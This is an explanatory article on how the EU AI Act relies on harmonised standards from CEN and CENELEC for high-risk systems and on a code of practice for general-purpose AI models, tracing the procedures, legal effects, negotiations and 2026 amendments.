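# EU harmonised standards for the AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI models

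## How EU law uses technical standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, leaves much of the technical detail to documents that other bodies write afterwards. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must control the software's risks, train it on suitable data and make it appropriately accurate, but the Act gives no figures or test methods. For AI systems in sensitive uses like this one, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that private standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, instead have a code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025.

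Harmonised standards are a much older instrument than the code of practice. They have supported EU laws on toys, machinery and many other products for decades, and the AI Act adopts the same legal framework almost unchanged.

### The division of labour since 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical rules into law, product by product. National governments agreed to change this method in the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), partly to stop the spread of separate, very technical directives. Under this New Approach, a law sets only the essential requirements that a product must meet for safety or another public interest. Standards organisations then write the technical specifications. These are voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product which follows them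 meets the essential requirements.

The governments insisted that essential requirements be precise enough to enforce, and for certifiers to apply even where no standard existed. A rule that a toy must not have parts a small child can swallow meets that condition fairly easily. The AI Act's requirement for an appropriate level of accuracy does not, because without a standard a certifier has no threshold and no agreed way to measure accuracy. AI standards therefore have to define more of what the law requires than standards were expected to under the 1985 scheme.

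The current rules are in *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, which defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that a recognised organisation adopts at the Commission's request for the application of EU harmonisation law. The recognised organisations are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). CEN and CENELEC, which write the AI standards, are private bodies. Their members are national standards organisations, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, from 34 countries according to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*. Most of their standards have no direct link to legislation. The European Parliament's *European standardisation* (2015) put the share that results from Commission requests at around 20%.

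### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, which sets out what the standard must cover and the deadline. The Commission department responsible for the law drafts the request and must consult the standards organisations, experts from the member states, and the EU-funded associations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms. The draft then goes to a committee of member states, which must approve it by qualified majority. If the committee approves it, the Commission must adopt it unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Vademecum on European standardisation in support of Union legislation and policies* (2015), a handbook for officials. In very exceptional circumstances, the Commission may decide not to adopt the request.

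The standards organisation has one month to accept or refuse the request. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national standards bodies may make this decision, and only they may decide to start the necessary projects or adopt the finished standards. At CEN and CENELEC, the Technical Boards, where each member has one permanent delegate, decide whether to accept.

The internal rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026) set the majorities for accepting a request and for approving a standard. In CEN, a proposal needs at least 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the weighted votes. Abstentions do not count in either body.

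When the Commission has requested the work, officials also count the votes twice, once for all members and once for only those from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). CEN-CENELEC (2023) introduced this double count for decisions launched from 10 July 2023. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a standard passes if the EEA members are in favour, even if the full membership is against. If the full membership is in favour but the EEA members are against, the Technical Boards discuss the matter, and if they reach no consensus, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. The British and Turkish standards bodies can therefore help write a standard for EU law but cannot help outvote the EEA members on it.

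Once the organisation has accepted a request, a technical committee is responsible for the drafting. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in 2021. The text is written in working groups by individual experts whom national bodies appoint. The committee itself consists of national delegations. Its chair has no vote and must seek unanimity first, then consensus. Members can decide by majority only if both fail. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This demanding test gives a well-organised minority considerable room to slow a draft down. While a standard is in preparation, national bodies must not publish conflicting standards of their own.

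Commission officials may attend the meetings as observers, without a vote. In a reply to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards, the Commission described the officials' job as explaining the law and spotting problems early. It also said that it has no power to interfere in the technical substance as long as the organisations follow the required procedure and the content meets the law's essential requirements.

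A finished draft goes to public enquiry, when people outside the committee can comment on it. CEN's procedure allows five weeks for editing, normally eight for translation and national preparation, and twelve for the ballot. That adds up to 25 weeks before the committee deals with any comments. Companies, public authorities and consumer groups send their comments to their national body, which forms a national position and casts a weighted vote. The national body can approve, disapprove or abstain, and must give reasons for a negative vote. The committee must then examine every comment and decide how to handle it, even if it comes from a country that voted in favour.

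A second ballot, the formal vote, normally follows the enquiry. The committee can vote by simple majority to skip it if the draft reached the required majorities at the enquiry and the committee accepted no technical changes afterwards. CEN-CENELEC's public introduction gives a stricter condition, 100% approval at the enquiry, which does not appear in CEN's working procedure. After the formal vote, the technical content stays fixed until publication. National members then adopt the standard as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

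Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not yet give the standard legal effect. Under EU law, the Commission and the standards organisations first assess whether the document complies with the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission must publish its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, "without delay". This step is called citation. For many products, the Commission has hired outside consultants to check standards beforehand. For AI, it chose to use its own staff, who follow the same checklist as the consultants. The Commission's criteria include reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

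The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot rewrite it. It can send a defective standard back to the organisation that wrote it or issue technical rules of its own, called common specifications. Member states and the European Parliament may also object, before or after citation, that a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard, cite it with restrictions or not cite it. If the standard has already been cited, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. It therefore has the most influence on a standard's content when it words the request and when it accepts or rejects the result, and in the years between it can do little more than advise.

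### Presumption of conformity

Citation gives a standard its legal value, the presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity.

For example, EU law requires the parts of a toy for children under three to be too large to swallow or inhale. Under the test in the EN 71 series of toy standards, a part fails if it fits entirely inside a small cylinder of fixed size. If a toy passes, its manufacturer can cite the standard, and an inspector who still considers the parts dangerous has to show why. A manufacturer can also lawfully sell a toy checked with a different test of its own, but it then has to prove that this test gives the protection the law requires.

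Manufacturers can choose whether to apply a standard, but not applying one costs more. Under the scheme of the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer that applied a standard could in principle declare conformity itself, unless the directive for that product demanded more. One that did not needed certificates or test results from a third party. Later laws vary, but a firm that departs from the standard must still develop, document and defend its own method without knowing in advance whether an authority will accept its argument. A firm that follows the standard avoids most of that expense and can use the same document in every member country. Large companies with their own test laboratories can sometimes afford to use other methods. For most others, complying with the law in practice means following the voluntary standard, and the Court of Justice has come to treat cited standards as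 part of EU law.

The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each harmonised standard maps the standard's clauses to the articles of the law. Authorities also remain responsible for safety. Under the 1985 scheme, they could already take a dangerous product off the market even if it had a valid certificate, and the scheme allowed for the possibility that the standard itself was at fault.

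### Systems and models under the AI Act

The AI Act applies this approach to AI, with separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities. A model is a trained component that can serve many purposes, while a system is a working product with an interface and an intended use. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model, the firm is responsible for the tool and the model's developer is responsible for the model.

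The Act bans some uses of AI and imposes no rules, or only transparency rules, on most others. Its detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because it has a sensitive use that the Act lists. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples of these uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can obtain a loan. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements in areas including risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the harmonised standards are to supply the detail.

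A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only AI systems, and the Council and Parliament added the chapter on models during the negotiations. Article 53 of the Act sets the basic duties of model providers, who must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

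Under the Act, systemic risk is specific to the most capable models. It is the risk of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely because many products and users depend on the same model. The legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure directly, Article 51 presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The burden is then on the provider, who may argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

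Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not specify which evaluations a provider must run or how much remaining risk is acceptable.

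The AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024 within its department for digital policy, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office's staff also follow the work of JTC 21, and the Commission relies on them to assess the AI standards before it cites them. The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, with the same presumption of conformity, but according to the European Parliament the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It pointed providers to the code of practice, which does not carry that presumption.

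## 2021 to 2023: the Commission asks for AI standards

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law. André's *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a set of slides from the Commission's digital department, explains that AI systems are products, that the usual product safety rules apply to them with an added layer of fundamental rights, and that standards are one way to comply. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) acknowledges that standards writers were for the first time developing detailed specifications and test methods for risks to fundamental rights on the basis of product safety law. Testing whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly, for example, requires more than a simple instrument like the cylinder in the toy test.

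In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early legal analysis of the proposal, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote that interpreting the essential requirements without following the standards was "easier said than done" for a provider. They noted that the proposal explicitly required providers to consult the standards anyway, and called CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the draft law. The Commission expected the first standards to appear in the Official Journal in 2024 or 2025, around the time the law would start to apply.

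### A committee older than the proposal

CEN and CENELEC had prepared for this work. According to the European Commission's rolling plan for digital standards, they set up a focus group on AI in December 2018, and a roadmap followed. *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced the joint committee, JTC 21, on 3 March, seven weeks before the Commission's proposal. The Commission's FAQ dates the committee itself to June 2021.

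Danish Standards, Denmark's national body, runs the secretariat of JTC 21 and of three of its five working groups. One group advises on strategy. The other four deal with operational aspects, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity.

JTC 21 at first expected to take much of its work from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, was already active. CEN-CENELEC wanted it to find and adopt their standards, and its *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) gives support for SC 42 as a reason for having a European committee. Adopting an international text saves drafting time, and companies that sell worldwide can use one document everywhere. By June 2025 JTC 21 had published 11 documents, most of them from ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's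 *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). None of them gave a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### From the draft request to the decision

The Commission started on its request while the Council and Parliament were still negotiating the law. Frost (2022) reported for ETSI, in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence*, that the Commission had sent a first draft to the European standards organisations by June 2022. The Commission addressed the next version, its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* of 5 December 2022, to CEN and CENELEC alone. They had to consult ETSI about cybersecurity, but if the three could not agree on a contribution, CEN and CENELEC only had to explain why. In *Standardisation Request AI*, the German digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the early start, hoping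 it would produce standards in time, but objected to ETSI's exclusion.

The December draft listed ten subject areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, and set a deadline of 31 January 2025 for all of them. CEN and CENELEC had to submit a work programme within four months and report to the Commission every six months.

The Commission adopted the final decision, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023. Catalogues such as iTeh Standards list it by its mandate number, *M/593*. The Commission kept the ten areas and the half-yearly reports but moved the deadline to April 2025 and the expiry date from November 2025 to February 2026. It also required the standards to take account of data protection, which the December draft had not mentioned. According to André's timeline, CEN and CENELEC accepted the request in June 2023 and adopted the work programme in September.

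The schedule was tight, with a little over 23 months between the decision and the deadline. CEN normally needs 25 weeks to prepare and hold the public enquiry, which left the experts less than 18 months to agree on the scope of each standard, write it, deal with the comments and hold any formal vote. They missed the deadline, and the Commission replaced the request in June 2025.

The early start also created a legal problem. A harmonised standard supports an existing EU law, and in May 2023 the AI Act was still a proposal. The Commission therefore asked for "European standards or European standardisation deliverables", and it had to revise the request before any of the results could become harmonised standards. It had warned in the December draft that it might revise the request once the Council and Parliament adopted the Act. Meanwhile, experts were drafting standards for a law whose text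 could still change. For instance, the negotiators added a definition of risk after the risk management work had begun.

The Commission's December draft went further on participation than a purely technical request would need to. It required CEN and CENELEC to plan how they would involve small firms and civil society and obtain expertise in fundamental rights. They had to show evidence of these efforts in every report and tell the Commission about any undue interference that threatened its policy objectives or the public interest. However, the draft set no quotas and gave these groups no vote. CEN and CENELEC could comply by documenting their efforts, and the national bodies kept the final decision.

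### Nothing on general-purpose models

The Commission did not ask for standards on general-purpose models. The December 2022 draft request does not mention them, and its requirements refer to the high-risk systems in the 2021 proposal. After the Act became law, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, confirmed in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the request "excludes obligations for general-purpose AI models".

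The exclusion covers only the duties of model developers. The Joint Research Centre expects the standards to work for high-risk systems built on such models. It also notes that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

As André notes, the final Act also requires the Commission to request documents on general-purpose models, but only on their energy-efficient development. Yet the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the 2023 decision, covers only high-risk systems and lists the same ten areas.

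The Commission's definition of the state of the art would in any case have made it difficult for the standards to cover the newest models. In the December draft, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC that the standards should reflect the state of the art, meaning accepted good practice and not necessarily experimental research. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, written while he chaired JTC 21, Hallensleben (2025) describes work on standards for generative AI as "still in its infancy" and gives a similar reason, that standardisation relies on a level of technical maturity.

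### The planned standards

The table matches the ten areas to the articles of the Act and to the main drafts, as listed in an early edition of the factsheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject area | Article | Main planned document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | AI risk management (prEN 18228) |
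| Data governance and quality | 10 | Quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284); managing bias (prEN 18283) |
| Record-keeping (logging) | 12 | AI trustworthiness framework, part 1 (prEN 18229-1) |
| Transparency | 13 | AI trustworthiness framework, part 1 |
| Human oversight | 14 | AI trustworthiness framework, part 1 |
| Accuracy | 15 | AI trustworthiness framework, part 2 (prEN 18229-2); evaluation of computer vision systems (prEN 18281) |
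| Robustness | 15 | AI trustworthiness framework, part 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Cybersecurity specifications (prEN 18282) |
| Quality management | 17 | Quality management system (prEN 18286) |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework |

JTC 21 later reorganised the trustworthiness framework, and by September 2026 Portail Qualité listed logging, transparency and human oversight as separate parts. Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, has no area of its own. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith complains that some sources put the number of standards for the Act as high as 40, far more than JTC 21 is writing for it. The committee also plans an overview to help companies understand how the documents fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the overview will contain no requirements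 and give no presumption of conformity.

The standards depend on each other. A provider first identifies the risks of its system, and the results should determine what data it needs, which events the system logs and what a human supervisor must be able to do. The quality management standard covers the provider's internal procedures, which must keep the system compliant after it goes on sale. The conformity assessment standard covers the people who check all this, whether they work for the provider or an outside body, and includes criteria for their competence.

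The Commission gave detailed instructions on a few subjects in the December draft. The cybersecurity standard had to cover data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and adversarial attacks, in which an attacker manipulates the trained model. The robustness standard had to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they are sold.

In both the draft and the final decision, the Commission also defined accuracy as the capability of a system to perform the task for which its developers designed it. It described the statistical measure, the share of correct results, as only one of several options. That measure can mislead. If 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a system that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate and misses every case. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had criticised the proposal on this point in early 2022. Shrishak (2023),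 in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, welcomed the definition but still considered the word "accuracy" misleading.

Even so, the Joint Research Centre doubts that the standards can prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants them to set out how a provider must choose its metrics and thresholds and what evidence it needs to justify the choice. A certifier would then have an agreed way to judge the provider's reasoning, but many products would still have no fixed limit.

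### Why an ISO/IEC risk standard was not enough

ISO and IEC had already published a document on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, in early 2023, before the Commission adopted its decision. It builds on ISO's general guidance on risk, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning those of the organisation that uses the document. The AI Act, by contrast, is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

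Suppose a firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool ranks people over 50 below equally qualified younger people. If the firm follows the international guidance, it considers how this could affect its own objectives. It might lose customers or have to pay damages. But rejected applicants rarely learn why the software ranked them low, so the firm may judge both outcomes unlikely and accept the risk. A conscientious firm could make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, but this would be its own decision.

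Article 9 requires the firm to start with the harm to applicants, who could lose a fair chance at a job. That harm is just as serious if nobody complains. The firm must therefore reduce the risk and, as the Joint Research Centre interprets the article, prove by testing that its measures work. It could remove graduation dates from the data, run the tool on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and compare the gap in ranking with a limit set beforehand.

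Adapting the international document would have taken more than a new definition of risk. ISO and IEC texts mostly deal with how an organisation manages itself, whereas the Act regulates each product from its design until after its sale. ISO/IEC 23894 also consists of guidance, and an inspector cannot find that a company has failed to meet a recommendation. According to the Joint Research Centre, a document that contains only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity.

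The mismatch varied by subject. The Joint Research Centre saw the same problem in international work on data quality, but thought that a planned ISO/IEC classification of transparency information could be a solid foundation and that some information security controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 series would apply to AI. Its researchers had examined the whole work plan shortly before the decision and found, in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), that international standards only partly covered the Act's requirements, although JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps.

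JTC 21 therefore had to write far more than its founders had expected. Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN and CENELEC, describe the result as a set of "homegrown" European standards, with ISO and IEC texts added where relevant. This took time, and the Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that the experts often struggled to agree even on which new standards to start and what they should cover.

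### The objection to delegation

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021 that standardisation was arguably "where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur", which meant that private bodies would make choices about values. They expected industry to lobby in these bodies, as it commonly does, and warned that some of the resulting standards might be quite different from the essential requirements.

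The standard on bias is an example of the kind of choice they had in mind. A recruitment tool could shortlist the same proportion of men and women, or it could make errors at the same rates for both. If the share of qualified applicants differs between the two groups, a tool that does better than chance cannot do both. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and statistics cannot settle that. In the December draft, the Commission asked for procedures to detect and address bias but did not choose a measure. It was much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it evidently could write such a choice into a request once it had made one. Oversight measures for those systems had to provide for the possibility that nobody acts on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

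Other critics doubted that the standards bodies were qualified for the task. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) describes the impression that the EU was delegating rules on fundamental rights to private bodies that lacked the necessary competence. She also notes that neither the proposal nor the draft request explained how AI standards should relate to those rights.

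The Commission responded to this kind of criticism in the conditions of its request. It wrote that the public interest "should take a prominent role" in the work and demanded expertise in fundamental rights. Shrishak found it unclear how the Commission would verify that standards served the public interest when some participants had business models that might not. The Commission's assessment of the standards before it cites them is a real safeguard, but it comes only after years of drafting.

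More expertise would help the experts recognise a question of rights, but it would not give them a mandate to answer it. The expertise was also hard to obtain. Most of the experts in a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. The institute also concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions that the essential requirements raise. If the bias standard only covers how providers justify their choice of measure, the company that sells the recruitment tool will choose between the two kinds of equality, at least until an authority or a court disagrees.

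## 2022 to 2024: why general-purpose models got a code of practice

When the Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023, EU law had no settled duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act contained none. The Council had adopted a position on these models about five months before the request, and Parliament voted on a very different one about three weeks after it, but neither proposed a code of practice. Negotiators added codes only in the final negotiations, after France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models.

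### What the Council and Parliament wanted

The Council's position dates from 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so national governments had negotiated nearly all of their text without knowing how quickly the public would take up such products.

The Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to what it called general-purpose AI systems, but only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act specifying how the requirements should apply. An implementing act is a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes. The Council wanted the Commission to consult those affected and study what was technically feasible before adopting the act.

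They had a practical reason for waiting, because the high-risk requirements are designed for systems with an intended use, and a general-purpose system has no single one. A firm that sells a recruitment tool can test whether the tool ranks older applicants fairly. The developer of the underlying language model does not know which customers will use it for recruitment, or with what data. The Council's plan left this problem to the Commission. The plan would also have put general-purpose AI under the same requirements as high-risk systems, and so probably under the same harmonised standards.

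Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It used the term foundation models for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and it wrote their developers' duties into the law itself. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, involve independent experts in testing, and register their models in an EU database. Parliament argued that companies which build on a model have no control over how it was developed. The recruitment firm may be unable to find a defect in the model, let alone repair it, so Parliament wanted the developer to share the responsibility.

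Under this plan, only one duty on foundation models, the one on environmental impact, depended on a future harmonised standard. Parliament also wanted the new AI Office to hold a regular dialogue with developers about compliance and best practices for governing themselves. This was the closest either institution came to proposing a code, but it would not have produced a document that a developer could sign and rely on.

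### The paper of November 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments intervened with a joint non-paper, a document that states a position without formally committing anyone. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the three wanted codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, instead of prescriptive obligations.

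In the paper, as quoted by TechInformed citing a Reuters report, the three governments argued mainly that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the risks lie in the applications. On this view, the law should regulate a recruitment tool, for example, but not the language model behind it. The governments also opposed what they called "un-tested norms".

According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the paper proposed that developers publish technical data sheets with information on their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. The codes would follow principles that the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process on AI, and a European body would draw up guidelines. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have to take part, but they would largely write the rules themselves and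 would not initially be fined for breaking them.

France and Germany also had foundation model developers to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and both companies pressed for lighter rules. Critics objected that codes without outside checks or sanctions would amount to a declaration of good intentions, and on 28 November a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern.

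The argument about applications works well for risks that depend on how a model is used. For example, nobody can say whether a language model treats job applicants fairly until someone builds a recruitment tool with it. The argument is weaker for abilities that are dangerous in almost any product. If a model can help attackers break into computer networks, every chatbot built on it may offer the same help, and the model's developer is in the best position to test for the ability and limit it. The final Act's rules on systemic risk follow this reasoning.

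The complaint about untested norms had more substance, because in 2023 there was no agreed method for measuring dangerous capabilities. But this was as much a problem for a code as for a statute, since whoever writes a code also has to decide which tests are good enough. A code did allow that decision to be made later and changed more easily. Table.Media, a German news service that had obtained the paper, reported that the three governments proposed codes for an interim period, and the paper left room for European standards to supplement the rules afterwards.

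### The deal of December 2023

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament won binding duties for all providers of general-purpose models, and further duties for those whose models pose systemic risk. The three governments did not get the exemption from statutory rules they wanted, but the Act made codes the main way for providers to show they comply.

The institutions have not published a record of these talks, so it is not certain who proposed the codes of practice. The November paper is the most likely origin, because it appeared only weeks before the deal and neither the Council's nor Parliament's position contained anything similar. The paper proposed codes in place of legal duties, but under the Act that the negotiators agreed, a provider has legal duties whether or not it signs a code, and the Commission can fine it for failing to meet them.

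### Relying on a code

Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice, "until a harmonised standard is published", to show that they meet the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data (European Commission, *Article 53*, online guide to the Act). A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers. If it follows neither a code nor a standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Article 55(2) repeats these rules for the additional duties on models with systemic risk.

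Relying on a code differs from having a presumption of conformity in who must prove their case. Suppose a developer tests its model for the ability to assist cyberattacks, exactly as the code describes, and the Commission considers the tests too weak. Adherence to the code is evidence in the developer's favour, but the developer still has to convince the Commission that the tests were adequate. If the developer had followed a cited standard instead, the Commission would have to show why the tests did not meet the law.

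The word "until", read literally, means that providers could no longer rely on the code once a standard appeared, even if the standard dealt with only one of their duties. Recital 117 of the Act's preamble suggests a more gradual change, in which a standard gives the presumption after the AI Office has assessed it as suitable to cover the relevant obligations. The sensible reading is that standards would replace the code duty by duty, but the Act does not say so.

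### How the Act provides for codes

Article 56 sets few rules about who writes a code. The AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" the drafting. It may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, industry, academics and independent experts may support the process. The article does not specify who decides when the participants disagree, whereas CEN's rules specify who votes, what majority is needed and what a committee must do with each comment. The AI Office was therefore largely free to design the procedure, and it appointed independent experts to chair the drafting.

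The Act is somewhat more specific about a code's content, which must at a minimum address the duties in Articles 53 and 55. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the policy choices behind the code, notes that this could include how providers keep their documentation up to date, how detailed the summary of training data must be, which systemic risks exist and where they come from, and how providers should assess and manage them. The legislators left nearly all of these questions to the drafters.

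Signing is voluntary, and a provider whose models pose no systemic risk can commit to only the basic duties. But under the Act, the Commission takes commitments made under a code into account when it sets fines, which gives providers a reason to sign.

Before the 2026 amendments, Article 56 required a code to be ready by 2 May 2025, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If the participants could not finish one by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could issue "common rules" for the duties on general-purpose models through an implementing act. This gave developers a reason to cooperate, since the Commission might otherwise write stricter rules without them.

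It is less clear whether the Commission can still use this power. Article 56 puts the date of 2 August 2025 next to the failure to finish a code, then lists a finding of inadequacy as a separate condition. If the date applies only to the failure, the Commission could find years later that the code had become inadequate and impose common rules then. But the preamble appears to tie both conditions to the time when the Act starts to apply, which would mean that the power has lapsed.

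### Common specifications

Common rules are different from common specifications, the Commission's own substitute for harmonised standards. Common specifications give providers the presumption of conformity, while Article 56 does not attach one to common rules. The conditions are also much stricter. According to the European Commission's *Article 41*, another page of its guide, it can adopt common specifications only if it has first requested a harmonised standard and the request has failed in one of four ways:

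- no standards organisation accepted the request,
- the organisations missed the deadline,
- the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights,
- the standards do not comply with the request.

The Commission may also adopt common specifications only if the Official Journal cites no harmonised standard on the same requirements and the Commission does not expect it to cite one within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum and submit its draft to a committee of member states. If it later cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal the common specifications on the same points. The Commission's own rules are thus a last resort under the Act, even when the standards bodies are late.

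For high-risk systems, CEN and CENELEC's missed deadlines satisfy the first condition, but the second is not met as long as the Commission expects their standards reasonably soon. For general-purpose models, the first condition cannot yet be met because the Commission has not requested any standards. To replace the code with its own specifications that give a presumption of conformity, the Commission would first have to ask the standards organisations for standards and wait for them to refuse or fail to fulfil the request.

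The table compares the four ways in which a model provider can show compliance under the Act, including those that are not yet available.

| | Harmonised standard | Code of practice | Common specifications | Provider's own means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Participants in a process that the AI Office organises; independent experts chaired the first one | The Commission, after consulting the advisory forum | The provider |
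| Who approves it | National standards bodies vote, then the Commission assesses and cites it | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate, taking account of the AI Board's opinion | A committee of member states votes on the Commission's draft | Nobody in advance; the Commission assesses it afterwards |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | Helps to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Presumption of conformity for the duties covered; a provider that deviates must justify a solution that is at least equivalent | None of its own; the provider must show that its means are adequate |
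| How it is revised | The standards body revises it and the Commission assesses the new version | The AI Office encourages and facilitates a review, particularly when standards emerge | The Commission amends it, for instance after an objection from a member state | The provider changes it and must be able to defend the change |

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended two of these articles but left Articles 41, 53 and 55 unchanged.

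The larger change is in Article 56(6). Originally, the AI Office and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, jointly assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act never explained what this meant. One possible interpretation is that such a code would have become the only acceptable way to comply, even for companies that had not signed it. The amendment removed this power. The Commission now assesses the code itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The member states' representatives therefore now advise on the assessment instead of sharing in it, although the practical difference may be small because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

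The legislators explained in the preamble that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Article 53(4) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approval no longer exists. The preamble says that providers should be able to rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate, which is presumably what "approved" now means. It cites Article 54(2) for this, but that provision covers the representatives of foreign providers, and the reference is evidently a mistake for Article 55(2).

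The amendment to Article 40(2) concerns only standards for high-risk systems. The Commission must now request documents that help companies comply simultaneously with the AI Act and other product laws, such as those on medical devices.

### Twelve months

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. The code had to be ready three months before that, which left nine months to write it.

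Harmonised standards could not have met this timetable. If the Commission had requested standards for general-purpose models on the day the Act entered into force and allowed the same 23 months as for the high-risk standards, the deadline would have fallen in July 2026, eleven months after the duties began to apply. The Commission would still have had to assess the standards before citing them.

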